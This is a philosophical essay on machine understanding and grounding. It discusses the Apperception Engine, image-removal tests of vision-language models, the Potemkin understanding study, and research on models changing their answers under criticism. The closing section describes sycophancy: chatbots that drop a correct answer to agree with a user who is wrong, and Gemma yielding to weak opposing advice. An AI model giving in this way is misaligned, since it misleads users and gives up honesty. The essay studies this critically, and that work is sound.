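Othello-GPT receives only lists of moves, whereas a camera or microphone would seem to put a machine in touch with the things that text merely describes. Searle answered the robot reply by saying that a camera would only send the man in the room more characters, and a Kantian can partly agree. Kant gave the mind two basic powers, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* lists as receptivity and spontaneity. Receptivity is the capacity to be affected by things, and a camera gives a machine something like it. Spontaneity is what the mind contributes through its own activity, including judging. If sensors supply only receptivity, they add new causes of the machine's behavior without giving it reasons.

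### A machine built from Kant's theory

Richard Evans of DeepMind and Imperial College London designed a program, the Apperception Engine, that is supposed to have both powers. In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans (2022) finds an exact account in Kant of what it takes to make sense of sensory input. On this account, one must treat the input as representing objects that last through time and whose properties change according to general laws.

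Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, turned this into a task for a computer. The engine receives a series of moments, each with some sensor readings, such as "sensor a is on". The readings arrive as symbols, and the researchers also supply some constraints, for example that no sensor is both on and off. The engine then searches for a theory with four parts:

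- the objects, properties and relations there are, including some that no sensor detects
- the facts at the first moment
- general rules about what else is true at the same moment or the next one
- constraints on which facts exclude each other

A fact stays true until an incompatible fact replaces it. The theory explains the input if running the theory produces every reading. To *make sense* of the input, the theory must also meet four conditions of unity. A chain of relations must connect every object to every other (spatial unity). Every property and relation must appear in some constraint, as "on" does when it excludes "off" (conceptual unity). The facts at each moment must respect all the constraints (static unity), and causal rules must link each moment to the next (temporal unity).

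Suppose there are two sensors and ten moments, with a question mark for each missing reading.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Sensor b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

One theory adds a third object, c, which no sensor detects. The three objects form a ring in which b is to the right of a, c is to the right of b, and a is to the right of c. At first a and b are on and c is off. Each object then takes on the state its left-hand neighbour had a moment before. At moment 2, a is off because c was off, and b is on because a was on. This theory reproduces every recorded reading and supplies the missing ones. For example, a is off at moment 5, and both sensors are on at moment 10.

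Other theories fit equally well. The sensors might have nothing to do with each other and each go through the cycle on, on, off. Or they might move around three fixed cells, two black and one white, and be on whenever they are in a black one. The engine chooses the theory with the lowest cost:

cost = number of starting facts + number of terms in the rules

The ring needs six starting facts, three for the objects' states and three for which objects are next to each other. It has two rules with three terms each, so its size is 6 + 2 × 3 = 12. The other two theories have sizes of 16 and 17.

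Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, tested the program on 356 tasks. Most of the tasks used cellular automata, here rings of 11 cells in which each cell switches on or off depending on its own state and its neighbours'. A task counted as solved only if the engine got every missing reading right.

| Task | Number of tasks | Engine | Repeating the last reading | Simple neural network | Recurrent neural network |
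|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | 256 | 97.3% | 29.2% | 15.5% | 3.3% |
| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Letter sequences from intelligence tests | 30 | 76.7% | 33.3% | 17.9% | 18.7% |
| Combining light and touch | 20 | 85% | – | – | – |
| Tracking hidden objects | 20 | 90% | – | – | – |

The comparison with neural networks does not show what networks are unable to learn. The researchers trained each network on only one short sequence, which they say explains the weak results. They consider this fair because the engine also had only one sequence. But the engine started with a language designed for stating causal laws, and with templates for each kind of task that narrowed its search. The scores therefore show how far a program can get on very little data if it starts with suitable assumptions.

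The last two kinds of task matter most here. In one, the engine had to combine readings from light and touch sensors that had no direct connection, which it did by treating both as detecting the same cells. In the other, objects slid behind one another, and the engine worked out where they were while they were out of sight. The engine can also be wrong, since in seven of the cellular automaton tasks it found a theory that met all the conditions but made a false prediction. These results make a good case that the engine represents objects, though only the simulated ones in its tasks.

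It is less clear that Kant's conditions explain the system's success. When the researchers dropped the condition of spatial unity, the score on cellular automata fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%, and the score on music didn't change. Dropping conceptual unity reduced the score on cellular automata to 5.3%, but that is because facts in this system persist until something excludes them, so without constraints they never stop being true.

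### Whether making up rules is judging

Evans thinks that Kant's spontaneity is best understood as a machine writing a program for itself, without anyone telling it the right answer, and then running it. He emphasises that a Kantian thinker makes the rules that bind her. Unlike a car's rain sensor, such a machine does make up rules, but there are several reasons to doubt that Kant meant this by judgement.

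Evans himself says that a Kantian agent never stops revising its rules, and that an agent that did stop would be merely a machine. But the engine receives the whole sequence at once. If a researcher added ten more moments and ran it again, it might well produce a different theory, but it wouldn't be revising its earlier theory, because it would not have retained one.

Kant's rules also seem to differ in kind from the engine's. *Formalizing Kant's Rules* (Evans and Sergot 2020) interprets Kant's rules as conditional commands and permissions, and concludes that norms play a fundamental role in his logic. One can disobey a command, but the engine's rule that each object copies its left-hand neighbour only describes what the objects do. Evans could reply that the unity conditions are the real norms, since the engine rejects any theory that violates them. The engine can't ask whether these conditions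 are good ones, but most people have never asked this about their own standards of consistency either.

Evans also says that subpersonal processes unify what we sense. But McDowell describes judging as something the whole person does. If Evans is right about this, the engine may model something that has to happen in a person before she can judge, rather than the judging itself.

The most instructive difference is in how the engine treats a bad reading. The first version had to explain everything. Given twenty readings that were all "p" except for one "q" at the third moment, it invented three hidden properties that served only to count up to the exception. Evans and his colleagues then changed the cost to

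cost = length of the theory + β × number of readings the theory fails to explain

where β sets how much each unexplained reading counts. Now the engine can ignore a reading if explaining it would make the theory too long. This version was still right 88% of the time when as many as 30% of the readings were wrong, though it needed longer sequences than before.

The engine ignores a reading only because it doesn't fit the others, although this looks like doubting a sensor. John's trouble in the tie shop was that everything he saw was consistent, so comparing ties wouldn't have helped him.

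The engine comes closer to John in the tasks with light and touch. In these tasks, a touch sensor takes a few moments to spring back after being pressed, so it can still give a reading when the cell under it is already off. The engine's theory allows for this and thus distinguishes the sensor's reading from the state of the cell, which is a simple version of the difference between looking green and being green. Still, no one can play Jim's part by telling the engine that a sensor is faulty and having it reconsider.

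Evans draws a more ambitious conclusion from a later version that takes raw input, such as shades of grey encoded as numbers. If it sorts all the shades into one class, it needs hardly any theory, because the class never changes. If it sorts them into two, it needs rules for how the input changes from one class to the other. He concludes that we can perceive finer differences only if we have concepts and judgements to support them, and that this is why intuitions without concepts are blind. But the machine's dependence on rules comes from how he designed it. The woman comparing paint cards sees that two greens differ without any theory of how greens behave.

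### Taking the picture away

Vision-language models have far more sensory input than the Apperception Engine. They are language models that process images along with text, usually after another network has turned each image into vectors. When someone asks such a model what is in a photograph, the answer may depend on the photograph, on what people usually say in reply to such questions, or both. Researchers can separate these influences by asking the same question without the image.

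*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports tests of three models on three-dimensional puzzles, with and without the image. Some scores stayed nearly the same without the image, while on six kinds of puzzle they fell by an average of 13 to 43 percentage points. On a task about visible floors, all three models always answered "3" without the image, which was right in 43% of cases. When they wrote out their reasoning first, their score fell to 32% because they no longer always gave the most common answer. On another task, written reasoning without the image raised the score by about 10 points to 51.4%, still far below the models' 83.5% with the image and no written reasoning.

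Other questions are hard to answer without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. So these models do sometimes use what is in the picture, depending on the question. A high score only shows that a model uses the image if the score drops when the image is removed.

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) intervened on a model while it was writing its answer. Cutting off its access to the image before it had named the attribute in question made it less accurate. Replacing the internal states that came from the image shifted its answers towards what the substituted states encoded. This is like changing a disc on Othello-GPT's encoded board, and it is good evidence that the model's answer depends on states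 that carry information about the image.

Even so, a model's answers can depend only loosely on the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the object they were asking about with a different one, so that the right answer was always no. Six models still answered yes between 27% and 63% of the time. The researchers also gave five models the option of answering "unknown". Two of them chose it in about 80% of cases when heavy noise covered the image, and the other three almost never did. When there was no image, none of the five ever chose it, whereas a person asked about a photograph she hadn't been shown would ask to see it. These were fairly small models that anyone can download, and larger ones may do better.

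The reasons in a model's output sometimes describe events that never happened. In the shell game, someone hides an object under one of several identical cups and shuffles them, and the viewer has to track the object. All the models tested in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) did about as well as random guessing. Those with stronger reasoning abilities, such as Gemini 3 Pro, listed the swaps one by one, but they mixed up which cups had moved and included swaps that hadn't occurred. If the swaps had been real, the list would have been an excellent reason for the answer. John's mistake about the colour of a tie was at least about a tie he had seen, whereas an invented swap doesn't correspond to any event the model was shown.

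### A robot that writes down its next step

A robot can also be wrong in its movements, as when its gripper closes on nothing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* model takes in images and instructions and outputs movements. With its thinking mode on, it first writes what it is about to do. When told to sort clothes, it might write that it should move the gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes. That is a reason for the movement, and it refers to where the clothes are.

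*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the developer's own report, states that robots made considerably more progress on multi-step tasks when the thinking mode was on. The developer's explanation is that it is easier to turn a long instruction into short written steps, and then those steps into movements, than to turn the instruction directly into movements. The report also says that people can read the steps to see what the robot is planning, but the evidence for this is qualitative.

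Turning the text on and off shows that it helps, which is more than we know about many chains of thought. It doesn't show that the robot moves left *because* the clothes are there. The robot could be following the text as someone might follow her own shopping list without remembering why she wanted the things on it. To test this, one could move the clothes after the robot has written its step. If the robot is responding to the reason, it should drop the step rather than carry it out over an empty table.

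### Whether thought needs senses at all

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that sensors aren't necessary for thought. He defends the possibility of "pure thinkers", beings that think but have never had senses. If they are possible, the fact that a language model can't see or hear doesn't by itself show that it can't think.

Chalmers answers the objection that a pure thinker's thoughts would be about nothing by arguing that they could get their content from inference. For example, a pure thinker might understand numbers by grasping what follows from what in arithmetic. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have also suggested that the words of language models get meaning from their roles, but they offer this as an alternative to reference and truth. Chalmers holds that a pure thinker's thoughts also have conditions under which they are true,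 so the thought that there is no largest prime number is true because there isn't one.

Clear examples of a pure thinker to test our intuitions on are hard to find. Uriah Kriegel imagined a woman called Zoe who thinks without any sensory experience. But Zoe had such experiences in the past, and her brain still processes sensory information, so Chalmers counts her as almost a pure thinker. Someone who thinks thought depends on the senses can say that Zoe's thoughts are about trees because she used to see them.

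Stevan Harnad gave the best-known argument on the other side in 1990. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. You would go from one meaningless string of symbols to another and never reach a meaning. Harnad concluded that some symbols must be connected to things through the senses, and that the others can get their meaning from those. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun similarly argue that much of what people know was never in language, so a system trained only on text will miss it.

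Harnad's argument is more convincing for words like "zebra" than for words like "seven". Someone who could use "seven" correctly in every calculation would seem to know what it means. But Putnam's example of elms and beeches suggests that inference alone doesn't determine which tree a thought is about. Chalmers may well be right that a being without senses could think, but his opponents are right that it couldn't think about elms unless something other than senses connected it with them.

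McDowell is closer to Harnad here than one might expect. He holds that thoughts about things like ties must be answerable to experience, so he can't accept that a thinker without experience could have them. But he also wouldn't accept that a camera alone is enough for a machine to have such thoughts.

Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, notes an ambiguity in the word "grounding" that helps to explain why the two sides often talk past each other. AI researchers who call a system grounded roughly mean that its sensors and surroundings cause its processing, while philosophers use "grounding" for what makes something the case. Chalmers points out that vision-language models and robots clearly have some grounding in the first sense. Whether this causal connection makes their states about apples, for example, is a further question, and on theories such as Coelho Mollo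 and Millière's, the answer depends on what training selected those states to do.

### What a conceptualist would have to see

A conceptualist shouldn't require a particular kind of sensor, because John's eyes were as good before Jim's visit as after it. John can cite what he sees, doubt it when someone gives him a reason to, and discount it when he finds out what is wrong with the light. A machine that did all three would be using its input as a reason.

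Citing is the easiest to imitate, since a model can write "I can see that the tie is green" whether or not it received a picture. The sentence should count as citing the input only if changing the picture changes the answer appropriately. The swapped objects and invented swaps show that models often fail this condition, but the experiments that removed or replaced visual information show that they can meet it at least sometimes.

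To test doubting and discounting, one could show a model a photograph of a striped tie under a yellow lamp in a shop. Suppose it answers that the tie is green and striped. If a researcher tells it about the lamp, it should withdraw its claim about the colour but not the stripes, because a yellow lamp can't make a plain tie look striped. If she tells it instead that the shop is on a corner, it should withdraw nothing. This second remark serves the same purpose as the leaf in the chimpanzees' box. A model that gave up its answer after either remark would be responding to the interruption, not to what the remark implied about the picture.

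The two models that answered "unknown" for noisy pictures may have some ability to tell when their input is too poor to use. But they never gave that answer when the picture was missing, and a model that understood why noise matters would know that a missing picture is worse. Perhaps they had only learned to answer "unknown" to noise, as Brandom's parrot learned to say "That's red" when shown red things.

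## A model that defines a concept and then misapplies it

Two people go out to pick mushrooms. The woman learned from her grandmother to put certain pale ones, which are death caps, in a separate basket. She never gets it wrong, but nobody has told her what the basket is for. The man has read in a field guide that death caps destroy the liver and that cooking doesn't make them safe, but he couldn't recognise one in a wood. On Brandom's view, the woman has only a label, because she doesn't know what follows from a mushroom's being a death cap. Most people would say that the man has the concept of a death cap, since he can wonder whether there are any in this wood and decide to leave his basket empty.

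Gareth Evans, whose argument about colour shades started the debate over nonconceptual content, proposed a further condition on having a concept in *The Varieties of Reference*. His Generality Constraint holds that someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that this mushroom is deadly and that the soup is cold must also be able to think that the soup is deadly. Evans held this because he thought that having the concept of being deadly means knowing what it is for *any* suitable thing to be deadly. He made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that the soup is a prime number.

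The woman's skill at sorting doesn't by itself meet this condition. A machine with a camera could sort the mushrooms the same way, but it would have no way to apply that skill to soup.

The constraint is about thoughts, not sentences, so a language model doesn't meet it just by putting almost any subject together with any predicate. A program that fills the gaps in "The ___ is ___" from two lists of words can do that too. It also matters what the model can do with a new combination. If someone tells a good model that the soup is deadly, it will generally conclude that nobody should eat it. In this respect it is like the man with the field guide, but whether it can also find the mushrooms is a separate question.

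### Testing 32 concepts

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts with a failure of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't. The researchers think nobody who could explain the scheme would choose a word that doesn't rhyme and then agree that it doesn't. They call such a failure a *potemkin*, after the sham villages of the Russian story.

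They define the idea formally. Let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples of it. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f : X → {0, 1}

which gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f*, is correct. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any human whose answers match f* on those questions will match it everywhere. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haikus in the same way, so her definition is enough to reveal the mistake. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right although its f differs from f*. If models can do this, then an exam that works for people may not work for them.

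The researchers asked seven models to define 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested how well the models used the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Do these two words form a slant rhyme? | 0.55 | about 28% |
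| Generating | Write an analogy about friendship that includes the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two numbers in the classifying row differ because the researchers doubled the error rate there. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so with the doubling, a score of 1 means doing no better than chance.

A model could fail these tasks because it has a wrong but consistent idea of the concept, like the person with the odd haikus. The researchers tested this by asking nine models for examples and non-examples of each concept, then asking in a separate query whether each one was an example. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a small model trained to reason. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, failed 52% of the editing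 tasks even though it contradicted itself only 2% of the time.

In another test, the models wrote new questions, answered them and then graded the answers. Claude correctly stated that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. Its question was how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and it answered that they are third cousins. When grading, it marked this correct answer wrong, so it failed to recognise its own correct application of the concept. The brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren, the two people in the question, are third cousins.

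The models' grades were wrong in this sense about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on misunderstanding, because their method misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it. But the figure is a lower bound only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. Some could instead be slips, as when someone who knows what a third cousin is loses count of the generations.

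### How much the failures prove

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers tested no people. The omission is serious because the argument depends on a claim about what people would do. The post also accuses the researchers of doubling their scores to make them look worse, and halves all of them. But the scores for generating and editing weren't doubled, so halving those is a mistake. GPT-4o's score of 0.25 for generating literary examples, for instance, is 3 failures in 12 attempts. Even with the halved scores, the post's author suspects people would do better.

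Some of the tasks also required much more than the concept. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. The tasks on this concept asked a model to write a three-by-three table of payoffs for two players with exactly the specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any of the 18 numbers. An economist might need several attempts to do this. Two of the models failed every generating task in game theory. Claude 3.5 failed none of the generating tasks on psychological biases, which only required it to write a suitable example.

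The biases raise a different problem, because whether someone shows a bias is a matter of judgment. The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a given bias. The majority view counted as correct, so a model marked wrong may sometimes have agreed with the third psychologist. The models' error rates in classifying these posts ranged from 31% to 41%, compared with 9% to 27% in game theory, where there is a definite answer.

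A language model receives tokens and never hears words, which could explain mistakes about rhyme. A man deaf from birth might define rhyme perfectly and still think that "cough" rhymes with "though". Like the man with the field guide who can't recognise mushrooms, he would have the concept but lack the perceptual ability to apply it. But this explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o well, because it seemed to recognise that its words didn't rhyme. It had the information it needed and didn't use it when writing.

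Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that one definition is too little evidence of understanding. They separately analysed the cases where a model had both defined a concept correctly and classified several examples correctly, and found that this made it only modestly more likely to answer all of ten further questions correctly. That standard is demanding, because a model with a 0.9 chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, has a chance of only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of getting all ten right. We wouldn't usually say that a student who scores 90% doesn't understand the subject.

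So the study shows that a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in those models than many people assumed, but it doesn't establish that the models lacked these 32 concepts.

### Newer models, and the number 798

The seven models date from 2024 and January 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the study with models from 2026. Related studies have found similar gaps in somewhat later models. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, even though the reason it gave, that 90 hundredths is more than 11 hundredths, shows that 9.9 is larger.

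*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test that used deliberately wrong definitions. Every model accepted the same 69 of them. In one case, the researchers had taken a definition describing a standby element that takes over when a primary element fails, and removed the mention of the primary element. Both reasoning models accepted another 78 wrong definitions that at least one of the other models rejected. The researchers suspect that the reasoning models know enough to fill in what is missing. If so, accepting the definition is hardly a sign of ignorance, since a human engineer might read it the same way. It is more worrying that the models sometimes noted the problem in their written reasoning and then accepted the definition anyway.

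*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compares what two small OpenAI models stated with what they did in a simulated market, where sellers choose their positions along a line. GPT-4.1-mini acted correctly on what it knew only once in 135 judgements. With one style of prompt, GPT-5-mini's statements and actions were each correct 25.9% of the time, and the researchers write that the gap had closed, but their table still shows a gap of 14.8% for that prompt. The figures can both be right if there were 27 judgements and the gap counts correct statements paired with a wrong action. The model would then have made seven correct statements and taken seven correct actions, but only three of the correct statements would have been paired with a correct action. Equal scores for knowing and doing therefore don't show that a model acts because of what it knows.

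People who can explain a simple concept sometimes misapply it too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Gary Lupyan of people who could state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones. They were slow to judge that 798 is even and often called it odd, and many of those who got it right still said that 798 is "less even" than 400. Mancoridis and colleagues could answer that calling 798 odd is a slip, which most people would correct as soon as they thought about the last digit. That is probably true, but then the important difference between people and models is whether they can correct such errors, not whether they make them.

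### Reasoning about almost any subject

The man with the field guide could be very good at reasoning about death caps and still be unable to identify one in a wood. Models are likewise much better at reasoning than their Potemkin scores might suggest. Rothschild (2025) argues in *Language and Thought* that they reason across *domains*, psychologists' term for subject areas such as number, location and what other people want. He asks GPT-4o what will happen if an unopened roll of toilet paper is put on a table with one leg an inch too short. The model answers that the table will tilt towards the short leg and that gravity will move the roll that way. Rothschild offers this only as an illustration, but it is hard to believe that the model found the answer in a text about toilet paper and uneven tables.

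Rothschild adds that no AI system without extensive training in language reasons nearly as widely. He thinks this is because language leaves out most of what doesn't matter. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and the whole text of *War and Peace* about 3. A system that predicts how a video continues has to deal with every shadow and fold of cloth, whereas someone describing a table can mention only that one leg is short. If he is right, language makes general reasoning possible partly by reducing the amount of information a system has to process.

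The evidence for wide reasoning has grown since he wrote. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. Researchers still disagree, the article adds, about what the model is doing when it "reasons". But the model could not have looked up the answer to an unsolved problem, so anyone who thinks that models only repeat definitions has to explain how it solved this one.

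Rothschild, like McDowell, thinks that language transforms a mind, but they describe its role differently. McDowell thinks it allows a person to step back from an inclination and ask whether she should have it. Rothschild treats it as an efficient code, which a system might use to reach excellent conclusions without ever asking such a question. He also leaves open how much of *human* thinking depends on language. His argument therefore gives the conceptualist a reason to expect language users to reason well, but not to think that reasoning well is enough.

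### Understanding by degrees and in different ways

One model has solved an open problem in mathematics, and a different one has wrongly compared 9.11 with another decimal. If a single system did both, a simple yes or no would be a strange answer to whether it understands mathematics. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that cognitive abilities lie on a continuum, even among people, so a failure doesn't prove that a system lacks an ability altogether.

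Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, suggest that there may be different kinds of understanding. They describe human understanding as relying on concepts in the form of compact models of what causes what, while language models draw on statistical connections at a scale no person could manage. They ask whether this should count as a new, nonhuman form of understanding. In a 2022 survey they cite, 51% of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense". That phrase is vague enough that two researchers could agree about everything a model does and still answer differently.

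Mitchell and Krakauer also explain why high scores can mislead. An early language model called BERT did nearly as well as people on a test of choosing which of two statements fits an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they removed these clues from the test, BERT scored about as well as it would have by guessing.

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues propose sorting out such disputes by specifying which system we mean, what it is supposed to understand, and what we take understanding to be. The system might be a trained model, the same model with internet access, or the model together with a person who guides it. On *ability-based* accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do, and on *model-based* accounts it consists in what the system has inside, such as a representation of how things depend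 on each other. Someone might add a condition about the system's history or its conscious experience. The researchers don't choose between these accounts.

They illustrate the choice with two programs that predict how far something falls. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a table of past observations and is right 83% of the time. EQUATION calculates it from

d = ½gt²

where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. It ignores air resistance and is right only 76% of the time. On an account that identifies understanding with test scores, LOOK-UP understands falling better. On a model-based account, EQUATION does, because it contains the relation between time and distance.

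The philosopher James Woodward connects understanding with answering questions about what would happen if things were different, which favours EQUATION. Something that falls for two seconds on Earth travels about 19.6 metres. If we change g from 9.8 to about 1.6, EQUATION gives 3.2 metres for the Moon, whereas LOOK-UP can't answer without measurements of falls there. Yet a conceptualist can fairly say that neither program understands anything. A physicist knows that the formula is unreliable for a feather, but EQUATION will apply it anyway.

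In "Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz apply a graded account of understanding to the internal workings of language models, distinguishing three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if its activations contain a feature that links the different ways something can appear. It understands the state of the world if it learns facts that connect such features and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it stops relying on separate memorised facts and finds a procedure that unites them. For example, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a kind of clock with 113 hours. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and later developed a general method that also worked for new ones.

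Beckmann and Queloz think that the mixture of general procedures and shortcuts in language models makes their understanding unlike ours. This fits the Potemkin results, since one mechanism might produce the definition and another the poem. But the mixture also limits what we can conclude from a model's internal states. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) describes experiments with stories that contradict earlier facts about a character. The models' internal states differed between these stories and coherent ones at the point of contradiction, but their answers at the end didn't reliably distinguish the two. If a model has a feature that registers a contradiction but can't use it to answer a question about the story, it is generous to call that feature understanding.

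### Whether degrees change the subject

A conceptualist may suspect that test scores don't answer his question, which is whether a machine can treat something as a reason. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies words like "understanding" literally but by functional tests, and explicitly sets aside whether models "really" understand in some deeper sense. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly credits models with functional understanding in limited areas but denies them the human, experiential kind.

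Using a word in a new field can be harmless. We say that computers have memory, and nobody takes this to mean that they remember as people do. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) discusses understanding as a concept that travels in this way, and argues that there can be several such conceptual structures without the choice between them being arbitrary. He contrasts this view with conceptual analysis, which examines the concepts we already have, and with conceptual engineering, which tries to design better ones. He asks who has the authority to prescribe a better concept, and how they would get anyone else to adopt it. The same questions arise for a computer scientist who defines understanding by a test and for a philosopher who insists on the older meaning.

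A word can keep its old implications when it is used in a new field. If hospital staff hear that a program understands X-rays, they may expect it to notice when an image is upside down, because a radiologist would. Someone who introduces a functional sense of "understands" has to say that such expectations don't apply or show that they are justified.

The conceptualist's best argument is that a scale of understanding has to measure understanding rather than performance. LOOK-UP could reach 100% with a longer table and still not understand why anything falls. On this view, the graded accounts have shown that performance comes in degrees, but not that understanding does.

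The best reply is that grasp of a concept, which is what the conceptualist cares about, also comes in degrees. The tie seller John knew something about what it is for a tie to be green before Jim's visit and more afterwards, and children acquire their concepts gradually. If a machine could sort examples, draw the right conclusions, answer questions about what would have been different and correct its own mistakes, the conceptualist would have to name something else it lacked or accept that his question was about these abilities.

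This reply works only if correcting mistakes is on the list. Tyler Burge shows why in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), where he imagines a man who thinks the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis affects only joints. The man is surprised but gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Burge says the man had false beliefs about *arthritis*, so he had the concept although he misapplied it and could not have defined it properly. It seems important that the man accepts the correction and doesn't tell the doctor he meant something else by the word.

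A graded account of understanding that measures only scores does change the subject. It can answer the conceptualist if it also measures how far a system makes its definitions, examples and conclusions consistent, even if it never provides the sharp boundary the conceptualist wanted. The Potemkin study's measure of incoherence comes closer to this than its failure rates do. GPT-4o did badly on this measure and o3-mini did well. But the test's second query was separate from the first, so a model that rejected its own example couldn't see its earlier answer and had no chance to retract it.

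## A chatbot that changes its answer when challenged

In an ordinary conversation, a model can see what it said earlier, which it couldn't do in the Potemkin study's separate queries. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, it answers "Canberra", and she writes back that she is fairly sure it's Sydney. Some chatbots will apologise and agree with her. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means giving in to a user more than her evidence warrants. But if the chatbot had said "Sydney" and she had corrected it, changing the answer would have been right. So we can't tell from the change alone whether the chatbot responded to a reason.

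### Advice about the latitude of a town

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measures how far models change their minds and compares this with how far they should. The researchers asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a town, for example 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. They then told it that another language model, which they had invented, had chosen the same answer or the other one. They also told it how often this adviser was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half they replaced that answer with "xx".

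A language model's only record of what it said earlier in a conversation is the text, so the researchers could easily make the model forget an answer by deleting it from the text, which they couldn't do with a person. They could also calculate the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options.

Most of the results concern Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma abandoned its first answer 85% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. Gemma switched more often when the adviser was more accurate and less often when Gemma had initially been more confident, as something that weighs evidence should.

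To see how far it *should* have moved, suppose a model is 80% confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. If b is correct, there was a 30% chance that the adviser would say a. If a is correct, there was a 70% chance. The model's confidence in b should therefore become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

An ideal reasoner would be less sure than before but would keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice left its confidence 0.30 below the ideal on average. That would reduce an ideal 0.63 to 0.33, and the model would switch. When the first answer was visible, Gemma's confidence was about 0.09 too high on average. That would turn 0.63 into 0.72, so the model would keep its answer, as it should, but react too little to the advice.

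In a choice between two answers, an ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. An adviser who is right half the time should therefore never change anyone's mind. But when Gemma's answer was hidden, it usually followed such an adviser unless its own confidence was above about 0.77. With advisers who were right 60% and 70% of the time, this threshold rose to 0.92 and 0.96. Overall, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

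Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect. When Gemma could see the answer and got no advice, it never switched, and its confidence was 0.21 too high on average. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma's first answer came from the same weights and the same question, so seeing it again gave the model no new evidence. By contrast, a woman who finds "b" in her old notes can reasonably treat it as some evidence, since she may have looked it up at the time.

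Gemma wasn't just copying, though. In an easier test, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers 8.8% of the time. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also tended to stick to answers they could see.

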